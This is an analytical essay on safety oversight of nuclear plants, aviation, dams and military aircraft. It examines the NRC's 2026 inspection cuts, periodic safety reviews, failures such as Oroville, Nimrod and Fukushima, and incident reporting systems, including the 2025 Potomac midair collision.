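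The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing still paid the employees who approved designs for the FAA, and 39% of those who answered a company survey that year reported possible undue pressure.

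The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. During testing, Boeing made the software much more powerful at low speeds, but it didn't give the FAA's flight control specialists a revised safety assessment. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

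Delegation is hard to avoid when the firm understands its product better than the regulator does, but it tends to grow. A good record justifies handing over a little more, and the regulator's own engineers then get less practice at judging the work. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of approving each new 737 MAX before delivery. It began sharing that job with Boeing again in September 2025, with the two alternating weeks.

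### The cuts of 2026

The NRC's inspections are shrinking through open votes, which is an unusual way for inspections to weaken. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, partly to speed up approval of new reactors, and told the NRC to find ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to rewrite its regulations and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) then set out the staff's plan to cut inspection hours by 38%.

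| Subject | Hours a year per site before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| How the plant finds and fixes problems, and other reviews | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March 2026. They kept a smaller version of the team inspection that examines how well a plant finds and corrects its own faults, which the staff had wanted to drop. But they cut engineering inspections much further than the staff had asked. These had averaged 280 hours a year, and the staff proposed 175. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' decision to hold the 175-hour inspection only once every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of 79%. If a hidden design fault can appear at any time and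 an inspection always catches it, moving from yearly inspections to one every three years raises the average delay before anyone notices from six months to eighteen.

### Is the record good enough?

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, its public explanation of the cuts, opens by "recognizing 25 years of safe operations". That record is weak evidence of safety by itself. With roughly a hundred reactors running, 25 years without a core-damage accident is about 2,500 reactor-years, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the accident rate at about one per 800 reactor-years. At that rate, today's fleet of about 94 reactors would have an accident about every nine years.

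King's paper has a better argument, because it counts precursors. Their annual number has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and sudden reactor shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that plants have installed extra emergency equipment since the 2011 Fukushima accident, so a given fault is now less likely to lead to a meltdown. These are real reasons to think the reactors have become safer, and a regulator that never reduced its demands after an improvement would waste a lot of effort.

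They don't show that the plants would stay safe with fewer inspections, because the inspections may have contributed to the improvement. A count of findings can also mislead. In King's figures, low-level findings dipped in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again once inspectors caught up. Fewer inspections will probably produce fewer findings again, whatever condition the plants are in.

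The staff proposed dropping the team inspection because none of the 12 White findings under its parent procedure in ten years had come from the team's visits. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, objected to judging engineering inspections in a similar way. They are meant to show how close equipment is to failing, so most of what they find will look minor. Marzano wanted them to stay annual but lost that argument.

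King's paper acknowledges that without big team inspections, inspectors may miss some hidden faults and notice the early signs of decline later. It also cites survey data and the industry's performance to recommend fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem that nearly caused an accident at Davis-Besse. Region III, the Midwestern office that oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur, according to the paper's sign-off sheet.

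### Small faults drop out of sight

The commissioners also changed which faults inspectors write up. Under the new rules, a fault generally counts as more than minor only if it has had some actual impact. If it just reduces a safety margin and the equipment can still do its job, inspectors will treat it as minor and leave it out of the public record, though the plant must still fix it.

Drift consists largely of small losses of margin. The NRC's rules on objectivity, as of March 2025, also forbid inspectors to chart or analyse trends in minor issues, apparently to stop them bothering plants about trivial matters. Together, the two rules make it harder for inspectors to notice that a plant's margins are shrinking year after year. Naval Reactors, by contrast, collects reports even of blown fuses. The surviving team inspection could detect some of this decline by reading the plant's own records,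 but it will now take place only every three years.

Crowell voted for most of the changes but, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, corrected the staff's claim that inspection hours had barely moved since 2000. Hours peaked at nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, after Davis-Besse and the security reforms that followed the September 2001 attacks. The new total is about half that peak, which looks a lot like a slower cycle of panic and neglect.

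### Everything at once

The reform goes beyond the inspection cuts. The NRC is working on 27 new sets of rules under the executive order. By 2028 it will stop leading the mock attacks on nuclear plants and will instead observe while the plants run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency has also revised its procedure for staff who disagree with a decision, to shorten each case.

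GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 audit, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the agency special powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither and had only paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. A tool for identifying the skills it most needs was also late.

Many of the remaining inspectors may soon be helping with licensing. The commissioners told staff to prepare regional inspectors for that work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". Crowell pointed out that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed the NRC for being too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones.

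The strong case for faster licensing is mostly a case for hiring more reviewers, rather than for cutting inspections. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC didn't finish until early 2023. Delays like this cost developers a great deal and can keep open coal plants whose pollution kills people every year. At the NRC's rate of roughly $300 an hour, 773 fewer inspection hours save a site about $230,000 a year, plus the time its own staff spend on inspections. A site with two large reactors earns about that much from electricity in a few hours.

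*NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, stresses that more than 1,200 inspection hours a year will remain and that the NRC can add more if a plant gets worse. That is a fair point, and two full-time residents are still a much stronger presence than most hazardous industries have, but the NRC can add hours in response to a decline only if somebody notices it.

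### Would anyone notice in time?

The NRC plans to finish reviewing the effects of the new inspection programme by December 2028. Suppose the fleet has ten precursors a year and the cuts push the true rate up to fifteen. A statistical test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would have only about a 43% chance of detecting the change with one year of data, and about a 60% chance with two. The review could therefore easily miss a 50% increase in danger, and the same increase at a single plant would be almost impossible to detect.

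In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of so many changes. They also asked what circumstances or thresholds would lead it to restore a dropped requirement. The commissioners wrote only that staff could readjust inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance", which they did not define. The NRC could set a threshold now, such as a two-year total of precursors that would automatically bring back the old hours. Agreeing on one later would be much harder, with the inspectors gone and the plants used to fewer visits.

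## Does it work to make operators prove safety again every few years?

Inspectors mostly check a plant against the rules it already has to follow, so a plant could pass every inspection for forty years and still fall well short of what engineers would build today. Many countries therefore require operators to show again, on a fixed date, that an old facility is safe by present standards. In some countries, permission to operate lapses unless the operator succeeds. In others, permission has no end date, but the regulator reconsiders it at each review and can add conditions or close the facility.

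Scheduled reviews shift the burden of proof to the operator. Normally, an official who wants an expensive change during a quiet period has to show that something is wrong, with no accident to point to. At a scheduled review, the operator has to show that the plant is safe, and a clean record is only a small part of the evidence.

Nuclear plant operators usually prove safety again through a periodic safety review, a full re-examination about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, describes the method in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25, 2013). A draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, explains the interval. Over ten years, standards, staff and the hazards around a site are all likely to change, and small modifications accumulate. A longer gap would also mean losing the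 people who remember the previous review. If one employee in ten leaves each year, about 35% of those who worked on one review are still there for the next.

### A review, step by step

The operator and the regulator first agree on a basis document, which sets out what the review will cover, which standards apply and how the operator will rank any gaps. Standards issued after an agreed cut-off date don't count. Settling these terms in advance makes it harder for the operator to choose an easier standard after seeing the results.

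Teams from the operator then examine fourteen "safety factors", in five groups:

| Group | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| Plant | Design; actual condition of equipment; whether equipment would work in accident conditions; ageing |
| Safety analysis | Simulated accidents; accident probabilities; hazards such as fires and floods |
| Experience | The plant's own safety performance; lessons from other plants and research |
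| Management | Organization and safety culture; operating limits and procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
| Environment | Effects of radioactive releases |

Reviewers compare the plant's design with current standards clause by clause and record where it differs, even from standards written after the plant was built. This matters for plants like Finland's Olkiluoto, whose designers had not planned for a severe accident when they designed the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material inside. The owner later modified it, according to Chopra, Diercks and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports*.

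The operator next ranks the gaps by how much they matter for safety, using engineering judgement as well as calculated probabilities. It must fix some of them. It can leave a gap open if no "reasonably practicable" improvement exists, but it has to record why and look again later. It can also argue that a gap doesn't need fixing, and the matter is closed once the regulator agrees. Cost affects these judgements, and an operator who wants an easy review will argue that as many gaps as possible don't need fixing.

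A global assessment then considers all the findings together. Its team should include people who took no part in the earlier reviews. Gaps that are tolerable alone may be dangerous in combination, as on the Zeebrugge ferry. A strength can also make up for a weakness, for instance if well-trained staff have plenty of time to do by hand what a newer plant would do automatically.

Finally, the operator writes a plan of improvements with dates, and the regulator reviews the whole file. The regulator can run its own calculations, ask for more improvements and decide whether the licence is still valid. Under the IAEA's guidance, a plant with an unacceptable risk should stop the relevant operations until it has made the necessary change or put adequate interim protection in place. The process should take no more than three years.

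The revision, known as DS535, keeps the ten-year interval and the fourteen factors. It mainly updates the sections on safety factors, global assessment and running plants beyond their original lifetime, according to *DS535*, a page from the German nuclear safety organization GRS. The 2013 guide expressed doubt that these reviews suited plants being dismantled, but the draft includes a section on them. It also covers reactors made of several modules and says operators should not skip reviews just because they periodically replace whole modules. The IAEA has sent the draft to member states for comment.

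### What France got for its money

France sets no fixed lifetime for its reactors and reviews each one every ten years. EDF, the state-owned operator, built them in large series, so it can study a whole series first and then check each reactor. The documents that Chopra and colleagues examined cover the third review of 34 reactors, which entered service between 1978 and 1988. EDF had replaced the sump strainers at all of them. The strainers filter the water that collects at the bottom of the reactor building after a leak, and if debris clogs them, the emergency pumps may be unable to cool the fuel.

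In the fourth review, the French regulator required much more. In February 2021 it agreed that the 32 of these reactors still operating could run beyond forty years if EDF brought them closer to the safety level of its newest design. EDF had to provide a way to spread and cool any molten fuel that broke through the reactor vessel, a system to remove heat from the building without venting radioactive gas, and extra cooling for the pools that hold spent fuel.

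EDF estimated in 2020 that its programme of upgrades and major maintenance would cost €49.4 billion between 2014 and 2025, or about €880 million for each of its 56 reactors. This overstates the cost of the reviews, because much of the money pays for replacing worn equipment and some of the upgrades were also prompted by the Fukushima accident. But the reviews gave EDF deadlines for improving reactors that had never had a meltdown, which few other institutional designs have done on this scale.

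The accident record can't show whether the upgrades work, so the case for them is based on engineering. For example, a reactor with a place to catch molten fuel is better protected than one without.

### The American exception

In the United States, by contrast, the NRC licenses a reactor for forty years and can then extend the licence by twenty years at a time. The forty-year term was based on economic and antitrust concerns, not a technical judgement about how long a reactor could last, according to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026).

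To renew a licence, the operator has to show how it will manage ageing in parts such as the reactor vessel, concrete, pipes and cables, but it doesn't have to compare the whole design with current standards. The NRC can impose new requirements at any time, but for most safety improvements its "backfit" rule requires it to show that the change would substantially increase protection and be worth the cost. In France, the operator might instead have to justify not making the same upgrade.

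The NRC defends this approach as equivalent to a review every ten years because its ongoing inspections, including those by resident inspectors, make operators maintain "continuous vigilance". The IAEA accepts such alternatives if they are broad, frequent and rigorous enough, and notes that they let operators fix problems as they arise instead of in one large programme. If a weakness comes to light at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the next review will be five years away on average, whereas an inspector could raise it the following week.

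But this defence depends on the inspections. In 2010 the NRC gave an IAEA team a table matching parts of its own system to the fourteen factors. The table relied on daily checks by resident inspectors and on inspections of components against their original design requirements. The commissioners' 2026 cuts fell heavily on engineering inspections, which cover that kind of component check, so the claim of equivalence is weaker now. It was already open to argument in 2010, because the same table acknowledged that American plants don't have to update their probabilistic safety assessments, which calculate how likely different combinations of failures are to cause an accident.

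### Longer licences and fewer reviewers

By November 2026, 25 American reactors held licences to run for eighty years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed 18 reactors' licences in a single year and finished one review in under twelve months. Fast reviews aren't necessarily a bad sign, since the agency has had decades to learn how reactors age.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a more important change, which would make renewals longer. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives the new term as forty years. The NRC argues that most reactors are already running beyond forty years under approved programmes for managing ageing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would open a path to 100 years of operation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The agency expected to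 publish the final rule in December, according to the society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*.

A reactor that runs for eighty years would have seven full reviews on the international ten-year schedule. Under the present American rules it needs two renewals. With forty-year renewals it would need one, and almost nobody who prepared the first application would still be working there when the next was due.

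The NRC also plans to stop sending every renewal application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent review panel of outside experts. A rule published on 17 November 2026 would make this change from February 2027 unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw it, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). Gayed, who writes for investors, thinks the panel was repeating work that NRC staff had already done. The committee's chairman supports the rule, which focuses the panel on new designs and major safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

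The NRC could still ask the panel about an unusual case, but somebody would first have to notice that it was unusual. The savings are also small. The NRC expects to save 87.5 review hours and $23,000 in travel on each renewal. At its usual hourly rate, that comes to less than $50,000 for a licence that lasts at least twenty years.

### What the NRC learned from foreign reviews

After a 2010 visit, an IAEA team suggested that the NRC learn from other countries' periodic reviews. The NRC hired Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, where Chopra and colleagues read 14 documents from nine countries. They found that most of these countries relied heavily on American standards, and that many of the problems described in the documents had already occurred in the United States.

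Some of the problems had not appeared in American guidance on ageing. At Olkiluoto, a steam pipe valve failed because the magnet holding it open had weakened with age. Rubbery seals on some of the plant's emergency diesel generators had become brittle, which could eventually have left several generators unable to start. At Sizewell B in England, the operator had no plans to inspect hard-to-reach parts of the electrical grounding system until the regulator required it.

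These findings are useful, but they don't prove that the American approach is worse. It was rarely clear from the documents how dangerous each fault was, and the documents varied too much for a fair comparison. The study also concentrated on six of the fourteen factors, mostly those related to ageing. It left out organization and safety culture, as well as hazard analysis, which covers floods and earthquakes, so it was a poor test of whether periodic reviews find problems outside the scope of American licence renewals.

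### Oroville: many reviews of the same mistake

In February 2017, part of the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California broke up while releasing water. Operators reduced the flow, and the lake rose and spilled over an emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the hillside below so quickly that officials feared the top of the emergency spillway would collapse. They ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate, but the dam itself held.

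The dam had been inspected frequently for almost fifty years, and outside consultants had reviewed it every five years. Independent engineers who investigated the failure found that neither the inspectors nor the consultants had recognized how weak the spillway was. Parts of its concrete slab were thin and lay on poor rock. The slab had cracked above its drains soon after construction, and a lot of water flowed through the drains. People first thought this was unusual, then accepted it as normal and kept repairing the cracks.

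Records from the dam's design and construction contained many of the clues. The investigators concluded that reviewers need to regularly and thoroughly re-examine how a structure was designed and built, in addition to inspecting it. The five-year reviews had not gone deep enough to do this. Environmental groups had also warned about the emergency spillway in 2005, when they asked for a concrete lining on the hillside during the dam's federal relicensing. Officials decided it wasn't needed.

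If eight independent reviews each have a 50% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all eight miss it is 1 in 256. But if each team accepts the previous team's conclusions, eight reviews may be little better than one. The same problem arises when operators follow the IAEA's advice to spend less effort on later reviews and concentrate on what has changed. That advice is sensible if the first review was right. The agency does tell reviewers to ask whether the previous review still holds, and that question probably deserves more than a paragraph in the review report.

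### Nimrod: proving what everyone already believed

Some industries require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It typically lists the hazards, makes a claim about each (for example, that a fire in this compartment won't reach the fuel) and gives the tests or calculations that support the claim. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. At first operators had to resubmit them every three years. In 2005 the government replaced this with a duty to review them thoroughly at least every five years, which leaves more of the judgement to the operator.

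The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft shows how a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people aboard. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The duct and the refuelling equipment had posed this danger for decades.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the job as finished with more than 40% of the hazards still open and over 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent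 safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that the format encourages this mistake, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the document, but calling it a "risk case" and making it short enough for people to use. Renaming it seems unlikely to do much alone. It would probably help more to have a separate team argue that the aircraft is dangerous, and to make the people who wrote the document respond.

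### Fukushima: the answer came but nobody had to act

The Nimrod's reviewers missed the danger, but engineers at TEPCO, the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. They based the estimate on a government research body's earthquake assessment. The plant's defences were designed for about 6 metres. Managers doubted the assessment and asked a civil engineering society to study the method further. TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

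A review was under way at the time. Japan had issued new earthquake guidelines in 2006, and the regulator had asked operators to check their existing plants against them, including for tsunami risk. TEPCO had planned to finish its check in 2009 but quietly postponed completion until 2016. In 2009 a geologist on the regulator's own panel warned that an earthquake in the year 869 had sent a huge tsunami into the same region. The regulator still approved another ten years of operation for Fukushima's oldest reactor in February 2011.

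The regulator had no legal power to make an existing plant meet a new standard, and it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. TEPCO could therefore keep studying the problem indefinitely. After the accident, Japan created a separate regulator and gave it the power to impose new standards on existing plants.

A deadline would have helped only if missing it had a consequence. The estimate was uncertain, and nobody could have built a complete sea wall immediately, but TEPCO had almost three years to move backup generators uphill or make its electrical equipment rooms watertight. The IAEA's rule about interim protection is meant for this situation, in which waiting for certainty would leave the plant exposed.

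### A review that can end in no

Reviews become a formality when everyone expects the same answer. Finding a serious fault creates work for the reviewer, the operator and the regulator, so all three are happier with a clean report. After a few clean reports, a new reviewer who disagrees also has to explain why the earlier reports were wrong.

New people help only if they have time to read the evidence and a reason to challenge it, and QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that they don't always have both. The IAEA recommends completely independent specialists for subjects such as safety culture, where employees would otherwise have to judge their own managers. It also offers countries a service that, by its own description, checks their review programmes against IAEA standards.

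With original records, newcomers don't have to rely only on the previous report. In the first review of an old plant, reviewers often find that the drawings don't match the plant, or that nobody knows why a part is designed the way it is. The IAEA tells operators to reconstruct missing design information before the review or early in it. This is slow work, but Oroville suggests that it may reveal faults that another site inspection would miss.

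A review against old rules mostly tests for wear, because the plant has already met those rules. Comparing the plant with a reactor built to new standards also reveals dangers that engineers didn't understand when they designed it. The comparison can set an unreasonable target, since making a 1980s plant match a 2020s one would cost too much, but the operator at least has to list the differences and defend them.

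Requiring operators to prove safety again works only if the regulator might actually refuse to let them continue. Suppose closing a plant would cost its owner $2 billion. If the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that a poor review will lead to closure, it can justify spending up to $20 million to remove that risk. If there is no chance of closure, the owner doesn't have this financial reason to pay for a careful review.

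The number of refusals understates this pressure, because owners often give up before being refused. In 1991 the owner of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was preparing one of the first American applications for licence renewal when NRC staff questioned whether the reactor vessel had become too brittle. The owner shut the plant and never restarted it. In 2013 the owner of Mühleberg in Switzerland decided to close its reactor in 2019, partly to avoid the investment that longer operation would require.

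A regulator cannot as easily threaten to refuse approval when a country depends on the facilities. Nuclear power supplies about two-thirds of France's electricity, and the French regulator could not easily close 32 reactors at once. It can still shut a single reactor or delay its restart after an outage, which costs the owner money every day.

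## Do standing duties to report keep risk in view?

A nuclear plant can go ten years between full safety reviews, and a lot of equipment can fail in that time without causing an accident. A duty to report brings those failures to someone's attention soon after they happen and gives regulators something to study when there are no accidents. American reactors had no meltdowns in 2024, but their operators filed 165 event reports, and the NRC identified ten accident precursors.

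Some reports are compulsory, such as those operators must file when certain equipment fails. Others are voluntary and confidential, and let individuals describe mistakes, often their own, in return for some protection. Scheduled reports go to a legislature or to other countries on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2025) explains that American law requires the agency to report to committees of Congress on its security inspections at least once a year. The law doesn't require the committees to reply, so they would break no rule by leaving the report unread.

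### How close did a reactor come?

The NRC grades nuclear events through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. It set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Analysts screen every event report and model the events that look serious. They enter the failures that occurred into the model, then calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed and let the core overheat.

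On 24 July 2024, unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost grid power. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a conditional probability of core damage of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose that once the grid has failed, there is a 1 in 2,500 chance that the diesels fail too, and then a 1 in 100 chance that staff can't restore cooling in time. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 250,000. The real model adds up the probabilities of many such sequences.

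When equipment is broken for a while, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. A relief valve at the same reactor failed to open in October 2024. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2025) estimated the added probability at 3 in a million.

A simple count of precursors can mislead because the threshold for sudden events varies by plant. A fault counts as a precursor if it adds a probability of at least 1 in a million, but the threshold for a sudden event can be higher. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana had a conditional probability of 6 in a million, higher than that of the power loss at South Texas, but it didn't count because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

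Counting precursors can also hide the events that matter most. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times the risk of each of the others. Hunter takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that oversight remains effective. But diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, tying the record set in 1990–1992.

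A fault is also counted only after someone finds it, as happened with the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The NRC classed it as a "significant" precursor, meaning one with a probability of core damage of at least 1 in 1,000.

### Telling someone who can't punish you

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

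The FAA ran its own reporting system for about a year, but it failed. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* recounts that the FAA then asked NASA to run one because NASA had no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

Anyone in aviation can file a report with NASA, which removes the names, and the FAA isn't allowed to ask who sent it. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days of the incident. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

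NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 1.4 million reports without ever revealing a reporter's identity, and has issued over 6,000 safety alerts, according to NASA. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of them, NASA found. That was about one alert for every 11 reports, compared with about one for every 230 over the system's whole life. Many later reports probably described known problems, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that NASA missed more hazards. But the volume of reports seems to have caused some strain. By the time yearly reports had grown from about 3,000 to 32,000, an evaluation by the FAA and NASA had found that the alert process needed improvement, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

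Voluntary reports are more useful for learning why something happened than for measuring how often it happens. If reports of one kind of mistake double, pilots may be making it more often or may just be more willing to admit it.

### Countries that question each other

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, requires each member government to submit a report on nuclear safety every three years. Other members send written questions about the report, then discuss the answers in groups in Vienna. Members submitted 5,481 questions for the April 2026 meeting and left only 79 unanswered, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). Given the number of questions, members clearly read at least some of the reports carefully.

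Thirteen of the 98 members filed no report, and 33 asked no questions. None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less than they might seem to. Meetings can also be delayed, as when the pandemic forced members to merge the meeting due in 2020 with the next one, leaving six years between meetings.

The treaty has no penalty for a country that ignores the review, and each group has to agree on its conclusions by consensus. In 2026 the groups listed 207 areas of good performance and 57 suggestions. Consensus makes it hard to be blunt about the worst problems. Russian forces have held Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022, and Russia tried to report on it as its own. The UK government rejected this in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). The main text of the members' summary mentions only that one unnamed country had lost control of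 an installation because of armed conflict.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The United States had gone about 16 years without a major airline crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the collision, and its chairwoman described the last minutes to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). American Airlines flight 5342 was approaching from the south when a controller asked the pilots to switch to runway 33, which meant circling over the east side of the Potomac. The helicopter was flying south along the east bank on Route 4, a charted path, during a pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. One controller was handling both helicopters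 and airplanes, although enough staff were on duty to split the job.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, but poor radio reception kept them from hearing that it was "circling". The airliner was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor pilot said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a common practice called visual separation. The controller agreed.

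An alarm in the tower went off 26 seconds before impact. The controller asked whether the crew could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key and blocked part of the instruction. The instructor again said the crew could see the airliner. The airliner's collision warning system called out "Traffic, traffic", but its designers had suppressed climb and descend instructions at such low altitudes to avoid false alarms.

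The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above Route 4's 200-foot limit. The Army hadn't made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be. But even obeying the limit would have left little room for error. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to runway 33. Many Army pilots thought the route kept them safely away from airplanes. Only about 7% of landings from the south used that runway, so the pilots rarely had reason to doubt this.

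### Twelve years of warnings

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the tower formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members recalled no formal reply, and the NTSB found no record of the proposal or any response. The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA refused because its charting rules used that term only for hazards on the ground.

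The table shows how many encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport each source recorded.

| Source | Period | Encounters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Compulsory reports by controllers | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Voluntary reports by controllers | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 2 |
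| NASA's reporting system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 26 |

The figure of 15,214 comes from radar data that analysts examined after the crash, not from reports that the FAA had ignored. The Air Current described the aircraft in all of these encounters as "dangerously close", but many of the pilots were probably keeping clear by eye, as the rules allowed. The 85 closest encounters, about 26 a year, are more worrying. Airline pilots alone reported about 18 close calls a year, though these may not have been the same events. Even without the radar analysis, there was enough evidence to justify a serious look at Route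 4.

The warnings were scattered and hard to pick out. The controllers' 90 compulsory reports were among 172,518 about the airport's airspace, or roughly one in 1,900. FAA software also flagged 874 encounters near the airport as risky between June 2022 and May 2025, but the agency's reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule and classed none as a near collision.

Airliners near the airport received fewer urgent collision warnings per flight than the national average, so a national comparison would also have been reassuring. But their systems couldn't give those warnings below about 900 feet, where airplanes landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4.

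### What makes a report hard to ignore?

A report needs a recipient who has to answer it. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must respond to NTSB recommendations within 90 days, and the NTSB publicly grades the responses. The controllers' working group had no right to a response. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 when runway 33 was in use, and three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether. The FAA probably acted so quickly more because 67 people had died than because of the legal deadline.

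An agency that must answer a safety recommendation can still reject it. After an NTSB recommendation about air tours, the FAA declined in November 2024 to require more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), such equipment could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

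A threshold set in advance would make it harder to keep putting off a decision. Suppose the FAA had promised to redesign any helicopter route with 20 encounters in a year as close as the 85 in the table. At the average rate, Route 4 and its neighbours would have reached that number by about July 2022, two and a half years before the crash. A good number is easy to pick in hindsight, and a poor one could force changes at airports where visual separation works well. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB recommends that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish every case and promptly notify those involved. These steps would make a threshold possible, but the recommendations don't set one.

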